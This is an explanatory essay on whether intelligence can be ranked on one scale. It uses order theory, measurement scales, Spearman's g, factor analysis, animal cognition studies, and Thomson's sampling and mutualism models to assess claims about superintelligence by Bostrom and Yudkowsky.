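# Does intelligence form a single scale on which machines can surpass humans?

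## What it means to rank minds on one scale

People compare minds on particular skills, as when they say one child is better than another at arithmetic, and overall, as when they say one child is more intelligent. Discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on the overall comparison. Researchers speak of "human-level" AI, meaning a system about as capable as a person, and of "superintelligence", meaning a system far more capable, as if minds could be ranked on a single scale. Two lines of thought about the future of AI appear to use that scale. One is the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. The other is the use of capability thresholds, which are rules that require extra safeguards, or a halt, once a system reaches a set level of ability. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether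 human intelligence is one thing or many, and much of that argument also applies to machines.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a "singularity", a point after which AI development escapes human control, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the dangers of such a future in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the first version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2020), the philosopher Vincent Müller wrote that both seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension and that intelligent agents are "totally-ordered in the mathematical sense". He added that neither discusses intelligence at any length.

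The computer scientist Ernest Davis had made this complaint before Müller, in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom writes differential equations for intelligence, which only makes sense if intelligence is a quantity with a single value. Davis expected Bostrom to defend this as a simplification. He thought the defence would fail because important parts of Bostrom's case become much weaker without the simplification, above all the expectation that AI will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

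The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, replied to Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015). MIRI pointed to a passage in which Bostrom offers to replace the single number with an ability profile, a list of a system's levels on several abilities, and to another in which he describes his equations as "intended for illustration only". Five years later, a reader made the same objection to Müller's entry in an online discussion, saying that *Superintelligence* explicitly denies that its argument needs intelligence to be one-dimensional. Another participant sided with Müller on a narrower point, finding Bostrom's account of intelligence too vague to show that events could unfold as he suggests.

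Bostrom's defenders are right that he didn't assert a single scale of intelligence. He also distinguishes several forms of superintelligence that excel at different kinds of task, as the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* explains, and that distinction would be of little use if he thought all minds could be ranked on one scale. Whether his argument relies on such a scale is harder to settle. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* identifies three conceptions of intelligence in the book: the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that humans do, skill at prediction and planning, and a measurable quantity along a single dimension. A disclaimer doesn't answer Davis, who claimed that the conclusion about speed weakens without a single number for intelligence. Answering him requires reconstructing the argument without that number.

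The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in early 2026, still describes AI systems that "surpass the human level of intelligence", but it no longer includes the sentence about total orders. Authors cut sentences for many reasons, so the omission is weak evidence that Müller changed his mind.

### Total orders, partial orders and dominance

"Totally ordered" has an exact meaning. Take a collection of things and a relation "at most as high as", written ≤. The relation is a partial order if it meets three conditions:

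- Everything is at most as high as itself.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x and y are the same thing.

A partial order is a total order if it also meets a fourth condition, that for any x and y, either x ≤ y or y ≤ x. The whole numbers in their usual order are an example. The fourth condition is the one at issue for minds, because it requires any two minds to be comparable.

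Three imaginary AI systems show how it can fail. Each has a level from 0 to 10 in mathematics, vision and planning.

| System | Mathematics | Vision | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 6 |

Written as rows of numbers, the profiles are A = (9,3,5), B = (4,8,5) and C = (10,9,6). The most cautious way to order them is to put one system above another only if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. It then dominates the other. C dominates both A and B. A beats B at mathematics and B beats A at vision, so neither dominates, and the two are incomparable. Dominance therefore gives a partial order of the profiles and not a total one. (Two different systems can share a profile, in which case they tie. Mathematicians call an ordering that allows such ties a preorder, and a ranking with ties in which every pair still gets an answer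 a total preorder.)

Incomparability is easy to confuse with a tie, but a small improvement shows the difference. Suppose engineers raise A's planning score from 5 to 6 and change nothing else. If A and B had been tied, any gain would put A ahead. But the improved A, at (9,3,6), still scores lower than B on vision, so neither dominates the other.

Ranking the three profiles by mathematics first, and using the other abilities only to break ties, gives the order C, A, B, while starting with vision gives C, B, A. Both rankings are total orders that respect every case of dominance. At least one such ranking exists for any finite set of systems, but people dispute whether one of the possible rankings is better justified than the others as the ranking by intelligence. C comes first in both orders here, which is why a claim that some machine surpasses humans may need much less than a full ranking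 of minds.

### Order, distance and cause

People who ask whether intelligence is "one-dimensional" may be asking any of three questions, and an answer to one is often mistaken for an answer to the others.

The ordinal question is whether any two systems can be ranked. If the levels in the table mean only "higher" and "lower", a researcher can relabel them in any way that keeps their order, for instance by squaring every mathematics level, without losing information. Adding the levels up is then a mistake, because the ranking by total can depend on the labels chosen. A and B both total 17 in the table, but squaring the mathematics levels puts A ahead by 89 to 29, and squaring the vision levels instead puts B ahead by 73 to 23, even though the order within each column is unchanged. C, which totals 25 in the table, comes top each time because it dominates A and B, and no relabelling that preserves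 order can change that.

The interval question is whether differences in intelligence between systems have sizes that can be compared. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* uses the standard example of temperature to separate meaningful comparisons from empty ones. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 36 and 18 degrees. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Changing the units of an interval scale preserves the ratios between gaps but not the ratios between the values themselves. Calling one system "twice as intelligent" as another would require a stronger scale, one with a true zero, as length has.

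Claims about AI often need at least an interval scale. Bostrom, following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny next to the difference between a man and a mouse. Davis accepted the remark as true and important but observed that nobody has a useful measure, or even a definition, of intelligence across animals. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because without a measure it isn't clear what makes one gap larger than the other. Claims about the shape of a growth curve face the same difficulty. A score that runs 1, 2, 4, 8 over successive years looks explosive. Its logarithm to base 2 runs 0, 1, 2, 3, which looks steady, yet both versions rank the four years' systems identically. Someone who says that intelligence will accelerate has to explain why one set of numbers is the right one, or restate the claim in terms of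 something with its own units, such as the time it takes to finish a piece of research.

Psychologists face this problem with their own tests. Scores of 10, 20 and 30 correct answers are evenly spaced, but the differences in ability between the people who earn them aren't necessarily equal. Michell (1997) charged that many psychological researchers are ignorant about the methods they use, especially measurement.

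The causal question is whether the ranking reflects one real quantity inside the systems. A thermometer reading depends on a physical state of the air, which also makes ice melt and metal expand. Statisticians, by contrast, compute a consumer price index from the prices of many goods. It is very useful, but a rise in the index does not make a loaf of bread cost more. An index, in this sense, is a number that people compute as a summary and that need not cause any of the things it summarises. An intelligence score could be like the thermometer reading or like the price index, and either would produce a tidy ranking.

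Davis listed some quantities associated with intelligence, namely processing speed, brain size and the size of various kinds of memory. They all have units and can grow very large, but he objected that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence, and that they don't seem to explain why some people are cleverer than others. So a scale of processing speed would easily pass the interval test, but we still wouldn't know whether it was a scale of intelligence.

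The three questions have partly independent answers. Things on an interval scale can be ranked, so a yes to the interval question implies a yes to the ordinal one, but neither implies a yes to the causal question. A single cause can also be at work in systems that dominance cannot rank, as is normal with human test scores.

### What test scores show

The evidence about humans comes from test batteries, sets of varied mental tests that the same people take. They may have to define words, repeat a string of digits from memory, or copy a pattern with coloured blocks. Researchers then calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is a number between −1 and 1. It is positive when people who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, negative when they tend to do badly on the other, and near zero when there is neither tendency.

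Scores on different mental tests almost always correlate positively across the people tested, even though time spent on languages may be time away from mathematics. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations among children's results in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical pitches apart. All 15 were positive, from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French. Psychologists have since repeated the finding with many test batteries.

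Factor analysis is a way of finding how few hidden variables could account for a table of correlations. The simplest version assumes a single general factor and gives each test a loading, which is the test's correlation with that factor. If the tests had only this factor in common, the correlation between any two of them would equal the product of their loadings. In a Scottish sample that took the 11 subtests of a standard adult intelligence battery, vocabulary had a loading of 0.83 and a test of finding similarities between words had a loading of 0.80. These loadings predict a correlation of 0.66, and the observed correlation was 0.67. The prediction was less accurate for block design, the pattern-copying test, and object assembly, a kind of jigsaw. Their loadings of 0.70 and 0.56 predict a correlation of 0.39, but the observed correlation was 0.58. The two tests evidently share something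 beyond the general factor, presumably skill with shapes. Results like this led psychologists to add narrower factors alongside the general one.

The general factor is called *g*. Spearman took it for a real mental ability, while others treat it as a statistical summary, but the arithmetic is the same on either view. Squaring a test's loading on *g* gives the share of the variation in its scores that *g* accounts for. In the Scottish sample, this was 69 percent for vocabulary and 23 percent for digit symbol, a speeded copying test. The average across the whole battery was 48 percent, within the 40 to 50 percent that human *g* usually accounts for. That is a lot for one number, but about half of the variation still comes from narrower abilities, the peculiarities of each test and error.

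Principal component analysis is a close relative with a more modest aim. It makes no supposition about hidden variables. It looks for the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the largest possible share of the differences between the people tested, and that sum is the first principal component. For *n* tests on a common footing that all correlate with one another at the same level *r*, the share comes to

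(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With 11 unrelated tests, the first component accounts for 1/11 of the variance, or 9 percent. The average correlation in the Scottish sample was about 0.42, which gives 47 percent. The formula uses only the number of tests and their correlation. A large first component therefore restates the positive correlations among the tests, known as the positive manifold, and adds no evidence about what produced them. Much of the literature on AI systems' scores reports this statistic, which summarizes how the scores correlate but doesn't identify the cause.

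A strong general factor does not put people in a total order either. Suppose that each score is the sum of a part that a person carries into every test and a part specific to that test, and that both parts vary equally from person to person. All the tests then correlate at 0.5, and by construction they have one common cause. Now pick two people at random. The first beats the second on every test only if her lead in the shared part is larger than the second person's lead in any of the separate parts. With *n* tests, one particular gap out of *n* + 1 equally variable gaps has to be the largest, which has probability 1/(*n* + 1). The second person is equally likely to beat the first on every test. The probability that one of them dominates the other is therefore 2/(*n* + 1), which is a half for three tests and one in six for eleven. With eleven tests, the two people are incomparable in the other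 five cases out of six, even though all their scores share a common factor and an average would rank them.

All of these statistics describe a particular population and may not hold for another. *g* is a dimension along which people differ, so it makes no sense to say that it makes up half of one person's mind. MIRI conceded that many human abilities correlate with *g* but saw no obvious reason to expect an equally informative number for general-purpose AI, particularly in its early stages. It gave the examples of the chess computer Deep Blue and Google Maps, for which a figure for "overall intelligence" would not show what each can and cannot do. Bostrom had made a similar point, writing that nobody would know what an AI with an IQ of 6,455 could do, since it might have little beyond special-purpose methods for solving test questions. Psychologists can infer something about a person's reasoning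 from a vocabulary score because the two are correlated in people. Researchers would have to find the same correlation in machines before making that inference about them.

### The positions and the disputed questions

Psychologists who follow Spearman hold a common-cause model, in which one real quantity in each person contributes to every test score. Their critics have built models without such a quantity that still produce the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among test scores. Some computer scientists prefer to construct a scale themselves by choosing a set of tasks and a weight for each. Pluralists think that abilities are too many and too uneven for any single ranking. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses a difficult case for a single scale, the philosopher Susan Schneider's "savant" AI, which far exceeds humans in restricted applications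 and falls far below them elsewhere. Defenders of the idea of superintelligence can accept nearly all of the pluralists' view and reply that a machine better than humans at every ability would surpass them even without a single scale. These groups disagree on four questions: whether AI systems in fact vary along one dimension, whether humans fit on the same scale, whether the argument for an intelligence explosion needs such a scale, and whether capability thresholds do.

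## The case for one underlying quantity

Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. Psychologists in Spearman's tradition explain it by supposing that every test draws on a single underlying quantity, which each person has in some amount. If they are right, a ranking of people by intelligence reflects a real property of those people, as a thermometer reading reflects the temperature of the air.

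### Spearman's model and the tetrad test

In his 1904 paper *General Intelligence*, Spearman tested the 24 oldest children of a village school on how finely they could tell apart pitches, shades of light and weights. Three people ranked the same children for cleverness in school or common sense outside it. The nine correlations between a sensory test and a ranking averaged only 0.38, but both kinds of measurement were noisy. The rankings correlated with one another at 0.55 on average, and the sensory tests at 0.25. Spearman corrected for the noise by dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25, which gives about 1. He concluded that the common element in the sensory tests was the same as the common element in the rankings.

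To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at a target of numbered bands, both aiming at the same series of numbers. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, the right answer. So the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold, but an estimate of 1 from 24 children is too uncertain to prove that two things are identical.

The model that grew out of this work describes each person's score on test *i* as

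score on test *i* = *a*ᵢ*g* + *s*ᵢ.

Here *g* is the person's level of general ability, *a*ᵢ is the test's loading, and *s*ᵢ covers skill specific to that test, plus error. Psychologists rescale *g* and all the scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they assume that the specific parts are uncorrelated with *g* and with one another. The correlation between tests *i* and *j* is then the average, over people, of the product of the two scores. Every term in that product that contains a specific part averages to zero, which leaves *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ, the product of loadings used earlier.

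Take four imaginary tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The model predicts these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Patterns | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (0.9) | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic (0.8) | 0.72 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Patterns (0.7) | 0.63 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 |
| Memory (0.6) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – |

A researcher sees only the correlations and has to infer the loadings from them. With three tests this is nearly always possible, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model, but with four tests the model can fail. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. If the model holds, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other gives the same product for every split, because each product contains all four loadings exactly once. In this example, 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 all equal 0.3024.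 Spearman's tetrad test checks whether these products are equal, apart from sampling error, for every set of four tests.

His own data come fairly close. For classics, English, pitch and music, the correlations in his 1904 table give products of 0.31, 0.34 and 0.34. The Scottish sample described earlier fails badly for some sets of four subtests. For vocabulary, similarities, block design and object assembly, the products are 0.39, 0.18 and 0.15. The first is much too large because the two verbal tests share something beyond *g*, and so do the two tests with shapes.

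Spearman had met the problem in 1904. He found that what two Latin exercises had in common correlated at 0.86, after correction, with what two French exercises had in common, so about a quarter of what each pair shared was specific to that language. He treated this as an exception that appears only when tests are very alike. Other psychologists, beginning with Cyril Burt, found too many exceptions for that explanation to hold, and by 1927 Spearman had reluctantly accepted "group" factors, which are shared by some tests but not others.

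Spearman's successors therefore defend a weaker model, with one general factor and several narrower ones. It fits the data much better but is harder to refute, since a researcher can add a narrower factor wherever a tetrad fails. Even if every tetrad had passed, that would not have proved that *g* exists, because the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that correlations can follow Spearman's pattern without a general ability producing them.

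### The evidence from people

The broadest support comes from the American psychologist John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 data sets for *Human cognitive abilities* (1993). The data came from studies published between 1925 and 1987 in some twenty countries, including Japan, Argentina and Saudi Arabia, according to *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*. Carroll first looked for factors among the tests and found narrow abilities. These correlated, so he looked for factors among them and found broad abilities. The broad abilities also correlated, and above them he found a single general factor, *g*. *Giftedness*, a recent review, lists over 70 abilities in the bottom layer and eight in the middle one, including fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and skill). The Scottish subtests that break the tetrad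 rule fit easily into this scheme, since block design and object assembly can share a broad visual ability as well as *g*.

Psychologists still disagree about how much the middle layer matters. In *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies*, Benson, Beaujean and colleagues (2018) reanalysed a selection of Carroll's data sets with newer methods. They judged that he had probably extracted too many broad abilities in most of them, and that almost none of those abilities gave a psychologist much information beyond *g*. This supports using a single number. But Benson and colleagues assessed how much the scores add for someone interpreting them, and a mere index could do well by that standard.

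McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the factor that statisticians extract from test scores, from "theoretical *g*", the still unidentified brain mechanism that would produce it. Carroll thought such a mechanism likely, perhaps one that affects how quickly and efficiently people process information. Yet he also wrote that *g* might be a "mathematical artifact" and that nobody had adequately shown it to be a true ability. The most widely used classification of abilities bears both Carroll's name and John Horn's, but Horn rejected theoretical *g* altogether. According to McGrew, both men were annoyed when the joint label led people to think they agreed.

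Horn also complained that *g* is a hodgepodge whose content depends on which tests are in the battery. Carroll partly conceded this, writing that a general factor takes its "flavour" from its ingredients. If a battery heavy on vocabulary and one heavy on puzzles produced different general factors, there would be no single *g* to rank people on.

Researchers can check this by giving several batteries to the same people. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues did so with three batteries in 2004 and found that the three *g* factors were completely correlated. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reported repeating the study with 500 Dutch seamen who had taken five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal tests. The *g* factors correlated at 0.95 or more, except with the one from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which has only four very similar pattern-completion tasks. The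 lowest correlation with that test was 0.77.

These figures indicate how often two measures would rank people in the same order. If two normally distributed quantities correlate at *r*, the probability that they order a random pair of people the same way is 1 − arccos(*r*)/π. That is 90 percent for *r* = 0.95 and 78 percent for 0.77. So two broad batteries would agree on the order of at least nine pairs in ten if we could measure each person's *g* without error. The choice of ranking would then be much less arbitrary than it seemed with A, B and C, whose order depended on which ability came first. This agreement is the best evidence for the common-cause view, but it isn't conclusive, because rival models in which tests draw on many overlapping processes may also predict it.

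Test scores also predict outcomes outside the testing room. The review *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that *g* predicts school achievement, occupational attainment, job performance, health and even survival better than any specific ability does alone. *g* also correlates with brain size and cortical thickness, though it seems to be a property of the whole brain rather than one region. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) notes that adding narrower abilities to *g* improves long-range forecasts of important outcomes. This predictive power shows that *g* is worth measuring and reflects more than skill at taking tests. It can't settle whether *g* is a cause, because an index can predict outcomes without causing them.

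### The evidence from animals

A general factor like *g* also appears in mice, which is evidence that *g* is not a product of schooling or of the way people write intelligence tests. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* describes an experiment on 56 mice from a genetically varied stock. Each mouse learned five tasks chosen to make different demands on the senses and on movement, including finding its way around, telling odours apart and associating a signal with something unpleasant. Performance correlated positively across all five, and one factor accounted for 38 percent of the differences between animals. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* reports 41 and 42 percent for two further groups of 30 mice, and likens these figures to the 38 to 50 percent typical of human test batteries.

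The mouse and Scottish results are less alike than the percentages suggest. Even if the five mouse tasks were unrelated, the first component would account for 20 percent of the variance, about twice its minimum share in the longer Scottish battery. By the formula given earlier, 42 percent across five tasks corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.28, well below the Scottish figure. With only 30 animals, chance correlations will also inflate the first component's share. The mice do still seem to show a positive manifold.

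Most bird species tested so far resemble mice and humans, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, but song sparrows' results needed two factors to explain, possibly because their performance was unreliable from year to year. Unreliability also makes low correlations between animal tasks hard to interpret. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* notes that the reliability of most animal tasks is unknown, and an unreliable task will correlate poorly with others even if the same ability underlies them all. Positive results can mislead too. According to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, if every task in a battery depends on learning by association, animals that are good at it will do well throughout, with no broader ability involved.

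Burkart and colleagues concluded that recent studies are consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but they called for more tests, especially in primates, of whether the statistical factor really measures reasoning and flexible behaviour. Several commentators thought they had gone too far. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) replied in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", so one can't infer from it how a mind works or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) stated their objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and also had concerns about ranking species by cognitive ability.

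A general factor in mice would show that mice differ from one another along a main dimension, but it would not put mice and humans on one scale. Humans also differ along a main dimension, and the two dimensions could be unrelated. To place both species on one scale, someone would need tasks that both can attempt and a reason to think that success means the same thing in each.

### Yudkowsky's scale

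The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky places species on one scale. In essays published in 2008, he complained that people imagine a line running from the village idiot to Einstein. He proposed a much longer line that extends beyond Einstein, with a mouse far down, a chimpanzee some way above it, and then the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point. On this view, an AI system could take years to pass the mouse and the chimpanzee and then pass the whole human range quickly, with little warning to people who had been watching for a machine as clever as a dull human.

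He puts all humans so close together for a biological reason. Complex organs need many genes working together, and in a species that reproduces sexually, such organs can only evolve if nearly everyone has them. So Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, tuned slightly differently, whereas a chimpanzee lacks something they both have.

Yudkowsky says the line measures intelligence, which he defines as the power to steer the world towards preferred outcomes, efficiently and across many domains. If an agent brings about an outcome so good by its own preferences that only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good, he scores this as 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times gives 1. In this definition, breadth matters as much as power. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, as he and Bostrom observed, but neither can learn to build what the other builds, while a human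 who watches them can learn to build both.

This definition has the units that the village-idiot picture lacks, and it applies to machines as easily as to animals. But it gives a number for each situation, not one for each mind. One agent might score 20 bits at chess and 3 at running a kitchen while another scores the reverse, as with A and B in the first table. To get a single figure, we have to decide how much each domain counts, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do with a formula. The number of bits also depends on how we divide up the possible outcomes.

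If the common-cause view held for minds in general, one capacity would produce success in every domain, and most reasonable weightings would give similar rankings, just as different test batteries do for people. But the human evidence for *g* can't establish that the view holds so widely, because, as Yudkowsky's own argument makes clear, factor analysis detects only what differs between the people tested. Whatever separates all humans from chimpanzees is shared by all humans, so it contributes nothing to the correlations among human test scores. Someone could therefore accept everything Spearman's followers say about *g* and still reject Yudkowsky's scale, or accept the scale and regard *g* as a minor matter of tuning.

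### How often a common cause produces a ranking

Suppose the common-cause view is true of some population. If *k* normally distributed abilities all correlate at 0.5, the chance that one person in a random pair dominates the other is 2/(*k* + 1), as derived earlier. For ten abilities, that is 18 percent. If the ten were uncorrelated, the chance would be 2/2¹⁰, or 0.2 percent, because each ability would be like a separate coin toss and either person could win all ten. A common cause therefore makes dominance about ninety times more frequent, but more than four in five pairs are still incomparable.

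Correlations other than 0.5 need a longer formula. Let *z* be the first person's lead in the shared part, in standard units. Once *z* is fixed, the leads in the separate abilities are independent of one another, and each is positive with probability Φ(*z*√(*r*/(1 − *r*))), where *r* is the correlation and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Raising this to the power *k* gives the chance of winning on every ability. Averaging over all values of *z*, and doubling because either person may be ahead, gives

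P(one dominates) = 2 ∫ Φ(*z*√(*r*/(1 − *r*)))ᵏ φ(*z*) d*z*,

where φ is the normal density. Some values are:

| Correlation between abilities | 8 abilities | 10 abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 18% |
| 0.82 | 52% | 49% |

The Scottish sample, with eleven subtests and an average correlation of 0.42, comes out at about 12 percent. The bottom row uses a figure for machines. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an average correlation of 0.82 between the scores of AI language models on eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. That is far higher than anything usual among people, and even so the formula leaves nearly half of all pairs incomparable. (It treats the models as random draws from one population, which is generous, since they span several years and the later ones tend to be better at everything.)

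Two people chosen at random are usually close in *g*, and dominance becomes more likely as the gap grows. Suppose again that ten abilities are correlated at 0.5, and that the first person's *g* is higher by one standard deviation, about 15 IQ points. She beats the second on all ten abilities only 6 percent of the time. With a lead of two standard deviations the figure is 44 percent, with three 84 percent, and with four 98 percent. A large enough gap in *g* is almost enough to produce dominance, provided the specific parts vary about as much as they do in this model. Someone who expects a machine to surpass humans this way is therefore assuming that its strengths and weaknesses will be no more uneven than a person's.

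A believer in *g* can accept the incomparable pairs, because on this view the ranking by intelligence is a ranking on *g*, and the specific parts are skills, which nobody ever supposed to line up. A physicist who can't sing is no less intelligent for it. Spearman made this argument in a footnote about the best musician in one of his schools, who was "far from standing high intellectually". He saw no conflict with his theory, because a correlation is a tendency, and one can even calculate from it how often exceptions will occur. Dividing the abilities more finely should also barely change people's order on *g*. Finer division does lower the chance of dominance, which at a correlation of 0.5 is only 2 percent for a hundred abilities, even though the people are the same.

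The reply is coherent and ranks every pair, but it makes "more intelligent" a weaker claim than it first appears. When *g* and the specific part contribute equally to a test, the person with the higher *g* gets the better score in only three out of four random pairs. To apply the ranking to machines, its defenders would also have to show that a machine has the same quantity that *g* measures in people, and Carroll wasn't sure, even after analyzing 460 data sets, that people have such a quantity.

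## Models that explain test correlations without a general ability

The case for *g* rests on correlations between test scores, so it weakens if something other than a general ability could produce them. Psychologists have worked out three models of how this could happen in some detail. In Thomson's sampling model, tests correlate because they use some of the same small elements of the mind. In the mutualism model, they correlate because separate abilities help one another to grow. In process overlap theory, tests share processes such as the control of attention, but no single process has to be used in all of them.

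### Sampling

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, used dice throws to build imaginary test scores that followed Spearman's pattern without any general factor. In the model's later form, the mind contains a great many small elements, which Thomson called bonds. He never committed himself on whether they were inherited traits, pieces of knowledge or habits of thought. Each test uses a random selection of bonds, and some tests use more than others.

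Suppose a mind has 100 bonds, that people differ on each bond independently, and that a test score is the sum of a person's levels on the bonds the test uses. If each bond has a variance of 1, a test that uses 50 bonds has a variance of 50. Two such tests share about 25 bonds, which makes their covariance 25. Their correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, or 25/50 = 0.5. For tests that use fractions *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ of *N* bonds, the expected correlation is

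*r* = *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*N* / √(*p*ᵢ*N* × *p*ⱼ*N*) = √(*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ).

No bond needs to take part in every test. If eleven tests each use half the bonds, the chance that all eleven use a given bond is 1 in 2,048.

These correlations also pass Spearman's tetrad test, because however four tests are split into two pairs, the product of the two pairs' correlations is √(*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄). A test's loading on *g* is √*p*. Spearman's followers read the square of that loading, *p*, as the share of the test's variation due to *g*, but in Thomson's model it is the share of the mind's bonds that the test uses. In the Scottish sample described earlier, that share would be 69 percent for vocabulary and 23 percent for digit symbol, and both models predict a correlation of 0.40 between the two tests.

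*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived the model after decades of neglect. A sequel, *Measuring mental capacity*, describes Thomson's model as statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's model but radically different as an account of how the brain works.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson only restated Spearman, because any bond can contribute to any test and so each bond is already a piece of general ability. The algebra partly supports this. A person's total over all 100 bonds correlates with each test at √*p*, which is the test's loading, so the total behaves as *g* should. The total is real, but two people can have the same total while being strong in entirely different bonds, just as two people can be equally wealthy when one owns houses and the other owns shares. A neuroscientist who looked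 for a single property of the brain that they share would not find it.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, both defenders of *g*, raised several objections to sampling. Some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although a narrow task should use few bonds. Tests that look unrelated, such as searching a display and searching one's memory, correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and leaves the others intact.

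The evidence from brain damage is the hardest to answer. If an injury removes 10 of 100 bonds, a test that uses a random 50 will miss all 10 less than once in a thousand cases, so nearly every injury should lower nearly every score a little. Willerman and Bailey (1987), in *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, thought the theory was probably wrong for the related reason that at least some verbal and nonverbal abilities seem to be independent in the brain. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that the facts behind Jensen's and Eysenck's objections are robust. A defender could also say that bonds come in organised groups, and that an injury can destroy one group by itself. That is plausible, and it would explain why two tests with shapes have more in common than *g* predicts, but it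 gives up the purely random draws that made the model so simple.

### Mutualism

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues took the model in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) from ecology. Suppose someone measures the water quality, plants and animals of many lakes and finds that lakes that do well on one measure tend to do well on the rest. Factor analysis would yield a general factor of lake quality. But the correlations could arise because the parts of a lake affect one another, even if there is no single beneficial ingredient that some lakes have more of than others.

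Mental abilities may do the same. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The model describes the growth of each process *i* by

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other processes. Here *x*ᵢ is the level of the process, *a*ᵢ its growth rate, *K*ᵢ the limit it would reach alone, and *M*ᵢⱼ the support it gets from process *j*. The first term produces an S-shaped curve that levels off, and the second adds the help from the other processes. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ and rearranging gives

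*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ,

or *x* = *K* + *Mx* in matrix notation. Every process ends at its own limit plus the support it receives. The growth rates and starting levels have dropped out.

With two processes that support each other equally, at strength *m*, the solution is

*x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *mK*₂)/(1 − *m*²) and *x*₂ = (*K*₂ + *mK*₁)/(1 − *m*²).

If the limits vary independently from person to person, with equal variance, the two final levels still correlate, at 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), because each depends on both limits. For *m* = 0.3, the correlation is about 0.55. With the same *m*, a child with limits of 10 in reasoning and 6 in vocabulary ends at 13.0 and 9.9. If her vocabulary limit were 10 instead, she would end at 14.3 in both, so her reasoning would be better even though its limit is unchanged.

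Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 16 processes whose limits were independent, and set every link between processes to 0.05. The correlations were close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. The equations imply this result because each process ends at a level proportional to its own limit plus one fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. That sum contributes to all of a person's scores, so it acts as a general factor, even though it may be high because of memory in one person and language in another.

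The links don't have to be equal. When the simulation used strong links within four groups of processes and weak links between them, it reproduced the layered structure that Carroll found, with four narrower factors and a general one above them. But the correlations depend heavily on the average strength of the links. By the same equations, 16 processes linked at 0.02 would correlate at 0.07, and at 0.06 they would correlate at 0.87. Above 1/15, or about 0.067, the levels grow without limit. So the model gives correlations like those in people only if the average link falls within a fairly narrow range, and it doesn't explain why the average would fall there.

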